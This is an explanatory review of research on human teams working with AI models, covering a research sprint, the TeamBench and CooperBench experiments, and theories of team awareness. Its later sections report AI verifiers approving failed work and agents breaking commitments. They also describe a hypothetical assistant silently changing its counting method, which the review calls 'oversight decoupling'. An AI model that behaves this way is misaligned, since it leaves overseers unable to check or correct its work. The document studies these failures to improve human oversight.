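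People in separate sessions also lost track of one another's work. Claude's summary of one team's hypotheses was full of unexplained acronyms, and other members had trouble understanding it. In another team, one person combined everyone's results by personal judgment. In the third team, some members sat idle while others chose a dataset. One participant called AI "a multiplier for personal work, not team work". Sankaran and Banerjee also note that the choice of research question passed to Claude in the first ten minutes without anyone saying so.

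When the researchers asked participants what they would change, they wanted a way to share their sessions and a tool that would let Claude draw on context from different team members. Two teams wanted Claude Code built into the shared workspace so they could stop copying and pasting. Nobody asked for a stronger model. Every team wanted to work through the stages one after another instead of in parallel, which would require no new software.

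Sankaran and Banerjee propose what they call Human-AI-Human collaboration, in which AI connects teammates' working contexts. Such a system could notice that Maya removed duplicates and Tom did not, show them the difference, and ask them to agree on a rule before the figures went into the report. The proposal has seven parts:

- share context across sessions and tools
- detect conflicting or duplicated work
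- make the team evaluate results together at set points
- log what the team decided about each result, where everyone can see it
- send results to the people with the right expertise, in terms they can follow
- record who owns each decision
- hold back new output when too much is waiting for review

They recommend testing shared context and joint evaluation first, comparing them with existing tools while giving the team the same amount of help in each case. The tests would measure how much output teammates review and reuse, and how often their separate pieces fail to fit together.

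The sprint shows what can go wrong even among experienced users, but it doesn't show that AI caused the problems. No team worked without AI, and four people writing a paper in 100 minutes would probably struggle to combine their work anyway. The three teams had similar problems, but they also had the same employer, deadline and task. The debrief question was about each team's most friction-filled moment, so the answers were bound to include some friction.

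The 27 missing decisions are also hard to interpret, because participants may have checked some results privately and the observers may have been too busy to record every decision. The teams could have accepted anywhere from 3 percent of the results unchanged, if they accepted none of the 27, to 85 percent, if they accepted them all.

The study's full title adds that "the AI worked" and "the research didn't", which is more than the study can support. Nobody independently rated the teams' papers, and nobody rated the complete draft that an autonomous AI system wrote on the same problem during the session. The paper's text is much more careful and presents the findings as hypotheses to test.

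### Controlled experiments with several people

A good test would randomly assign teams to private or connected assistants. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest large experiment. In it, 194 pairs of employees at the retailer Gap Inc. had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI. Half the pairs worked however they chose, and each person could use Microsoft Copilot separately. The other half had to discuss the plan in an online meeting and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript.

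The pairs with the joint procedure did much worse than the pairs who worked freely. According to Sankaran and Banerjee's summary of the results, their documents scored 4.96 points lower on a 22-point scale, and their odds of producing a document were 0.12 times those of the other pairs. For example, if 90 percent of the pairs who worked freely had produced a document, about 52 percent of the pairs with the joint procedure would have done so.

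This is weak evidence that private assistants are better, because most participants never carried out the joint procedure. Of the 165 participants the researchers could classify, 77 could not meet their partner online, 51 met but did not use Copilot together, and only 37 met and used it together. The pairs who worked freely also took part in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the AI model's grades for the documents depended partly on their length. Farach and colleagues also cite an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams with AI performed best, which shows that teams can work well with AI.

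Getting people to share more information does not necessarily improve a group's decisions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event. The relevant information was spread among the members, so each group had to pool it to find the best choice. An AI facilitator got groups to share more, mainly by drawing in the least active members, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the groups' decisions.

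It is also unclear how much assistants draw people away from one another. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people with an AI partner sent more messages than people with a human partner, but a smaller share of the messages were interpersonal, and they delegated more of the work. However, *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) reports that software teams did not collaborate less after they adopted AI, but spent less of their time together building things and more of it evaluating them. This finding comes mainly from observation and feedback sessions. The sprint teams had no time to evaluate results together, so their deadline may have mattered as much as their assistants.

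Experiments with several people and several assistants are rare, partly because researchers have needed custom software for each new design. *Pairit* (2026) presents a platform that is meant to solve this problem and can run live sessions with any number of people and AI agents.

### Shared memory and approval points

Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, tested two remedies in 1,482 sessions with simulated humans. An AI agent worked alone or with one or two of these simulated colleagues. The agent and the colleagues all ran on the same language model. One colleague had instructions to focus on data analysis, and the other on what the question meant and whether the evidence supported the answer. The teams used tables of data to answer 38 archaeology questions, such as when house sizes and daggers declined together for the second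 time.

Some teams started work right away. Others first wrote a shared memory, which listed who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer would need. In the fullest version of this preparation, the team then decided which actions would need approval and which member would give it. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent working alone scored 0.71.

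| Team | No added structure | Shared memory only | Approval points only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both colleagues | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Adding two colleagues with relevant expertise lowered the agent's average score unless the team had both shared memory and approval points. On the question about houses and daggers, both colleagues in the unstructured team contributed, but the final answer still used a faulty method of identifying the declines. In the structured team, the colleagues had to check the variables and evidence before the agent could edit the answer.

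Most of the differences in the table are small compared with their standard errors, which are about 0.05 to 0.07. The clearest difference is the three-member team's gain from 0.63 to 0.76. But that team was only 0.05 ahead of the agent working alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that any team did better than the agent alone.

The remedy might also be harder on real people, because messages in the three-member team rose from about 6 to 18 per session and simulated colleagues don't get tired of interruptions. The simulated colleagues also had no assistants of their own, so the experiment tested how a team coordinates around one agent.

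### When people approve an agent's work

Approval points help only if the person approving checks the work. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits software and data tasks into three roles. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot change the files, an executor does the work from a short brief, and a verifier decides whether to approve it. Most of the research tested AI agents, but 18 people also completed 40 sessions.

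| Who did the task | Sessions | Median time | Median actions | Approved as complete | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 12 | 11 minutes | 6 | Not recorded | 80% |
| One person with two agents | 17 | 3 minutes | 2 | 16 | 79% |
| Three people | 11 | 26 minutes | 39 | 11 | 60% |

People working with agents often approved the work within minutes, which looks like automation bias. When the researchers graded the submissions later, only 4 of these people's 17 passed every check, and none of the human teams' 11 did. The researchers could not fully reproduce one of the tests, so these counts may be too low. The human teams also had mostly hard tasks, so the table doesn't show that agents make better teammates than people.

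Members of the human teams filled in 32 surveys about what had most affected the outcome. In each one, they could choose up to three factors. They chose time pressure in 17 surveys, information missing across roles in 14, and missed verification in only 4. The sample is smaller than it looks because the surveys came from nine people, some of whom took part repeatedly.

Kim and colleagues note that participants rarely reported missed verification in these surveys, whereas AI verifiers approved 49 percent of the submissions that failed. But the human verifiers approved all 11 of their teams' submissions, several of which passed well under 90 percent of the checks. The participants may have reported few cases of missed verification because they never found out what they had missed, just as the pilots in the Boeing 737 experiment didn't know about the gaps in their own knowledge.

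Letting the assistants coordinate directly might not solve the problem. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents working together succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half as often as one agent doing the same work alone. They failed to pass on useful information, broke commitments and had wrong expectations of each other. The tests used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

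### Whether team awareness can include AI agents

Researchers developed the ideas of shared mental models and team awareness to describe human teams. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) extend these ideas to AI agents in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*. In their view, people and agents can know different things but need compatible understandings of the goals, the plan and who can do what. When they refer to an agent's "understanding", they mean only the information it holds about the team's work and how it acts on that information.

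In one example, an agent asked a small scientific team structured questions one at a time before an analysis, and the members often worked out the answers together. Three people gave three different answers to one question, which exposed a disagreement they could then resolve. The agent asked the questions to prepare for its own work, but they also helped the team build a shared mental model.

The same research found that such a model decays easily, and that access to the same files was not enough to maintain it in any of the three teams studied. Much of the scientific team's discussion never reached the agent, so the reasons for a decision often got lost when someone else took over the work. Members of a machine-learning team came to interpret their goals differently between meetings. Agents made this worse by increasing the team's output, so each person understood less of it. Lindley and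 colleagues also studied their own shared workspace, which held goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts. The agents consulted the written goals first, but these could be out of date, and conversations with agents were not included in the shared record.

In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from the view that perceiving, understanding and projecting are useful terms for what both people and agents need to do. But team awareness theory assumes that teammates who keep sharing what they know will resolve differences in their understanding, and the researchers doubt that this holds for an open-ended agent. Such an agent may revise its plan midway, give a fluent explanation that is hard to verify, or behave differently after a change to its model, tools or memory. By the time people have corrected their understanding of what it is doing, that understanding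 may be out of date.

Suppose Maya and Tom discover the problem with duplicates and agree on a rule. Later, while fixing an error, Maya's assistant starts treating all complaints from one customer as duplicates. The new totals look plausible. Maya and Tom still agree about the task, the figures and what to do next, but neither knows how the assistant is counting. Lou and colleagues call this kind of failure "oversight decoupling". They recommend that agents reveal their intermediate goals and what makes them change a plan, and that people reauthorize an agent before it goes beyond its original task or commits resources irreversibly.

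Neither position has strong evidence yet. Lindley and colleagues drew on real work, but they studied only a few teams, one of them their own, and had no comparison group. Lou and colleagues present no new data, and their argument concerns one person working with one agent. The quick approvals in TeamBench partly fit their concern, since people accepted work that failed at least one check. But those people seem to have looked at the work very little, whereas Lou and colleagues worry about people who pay attention and still lose oversight. The sprint fits their concern less well, because its participants knew they were not keeping up.

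A more direct test would give teams a shared record and regular joint reviews, then change an assistant's method partway through. If the teams usually caught the change, that would support extending team awareness to agents. If they became more confident that they agreed but missed the change, Lou and colleagues would have a much stronger case. In the meantime, having agents report changes of method seems sensible, since both positions imply that people need to know about them.

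### Understanding an assistant that someone else uses

Critch and Krueger (2020) raised a more general version of this problem in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, before such assistants were common. They asked how one party can understand an AI system that another party develops, owns or mainly uses, how to respect the other party's privacy, and how to choose the most important questions when there are few chances to observe the system.

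Their agenda was about preventing human extinction, so they had much more powerful systems in mind than an office assistant. They proposed research under this heading to work out what resources a group would need to build a dangerously powerful system, so that outsiders would know which groups to register and audit.

Some later work lets a team share the assistant. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) describes a prototype editor in which users create agents that appear as shared objects, with a common list of the agents' tasks. Colleagues can therefore see which agents exist and what someone has asked each one to do.

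In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied a shared agent in everyday use at Google. Over five months, more than 20 teams had an agent in their group chats and documents, where it could summarize discussions, file bug reports and schedule meetings, sometimes without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users and found that the agent struggled with the unwritten habits that teams rely on. Users also disagreed about what kind of colleague, if any, it was.

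The Google agent's designers had to address Critch and Krueger's question about privacy. They kept each person's one-to-one conversations with the agent out of the context it used in group chats, and people could tag a message or document to stop the agent from reading it. These protections are reasonable, but they bring back part of the original problem. If Maya told such an agent in a private chat about the duplicates, it could not use that information when Tom asked in the group chat about the figures.

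Opening every session to everyone would also be a poor solution, because it would expose private information and give colleagues more to read when the sprint teams already had more than they could check. Tom needed only one line saying that Maya's count excluded duplicates. An assistant could attach a short note to each result, listing the instructions that affected it, its sources, what a person had checked and what had changed since the last version. Maya would still have to read the note before sending it, because the assistant might not know which details mattered to Tom.
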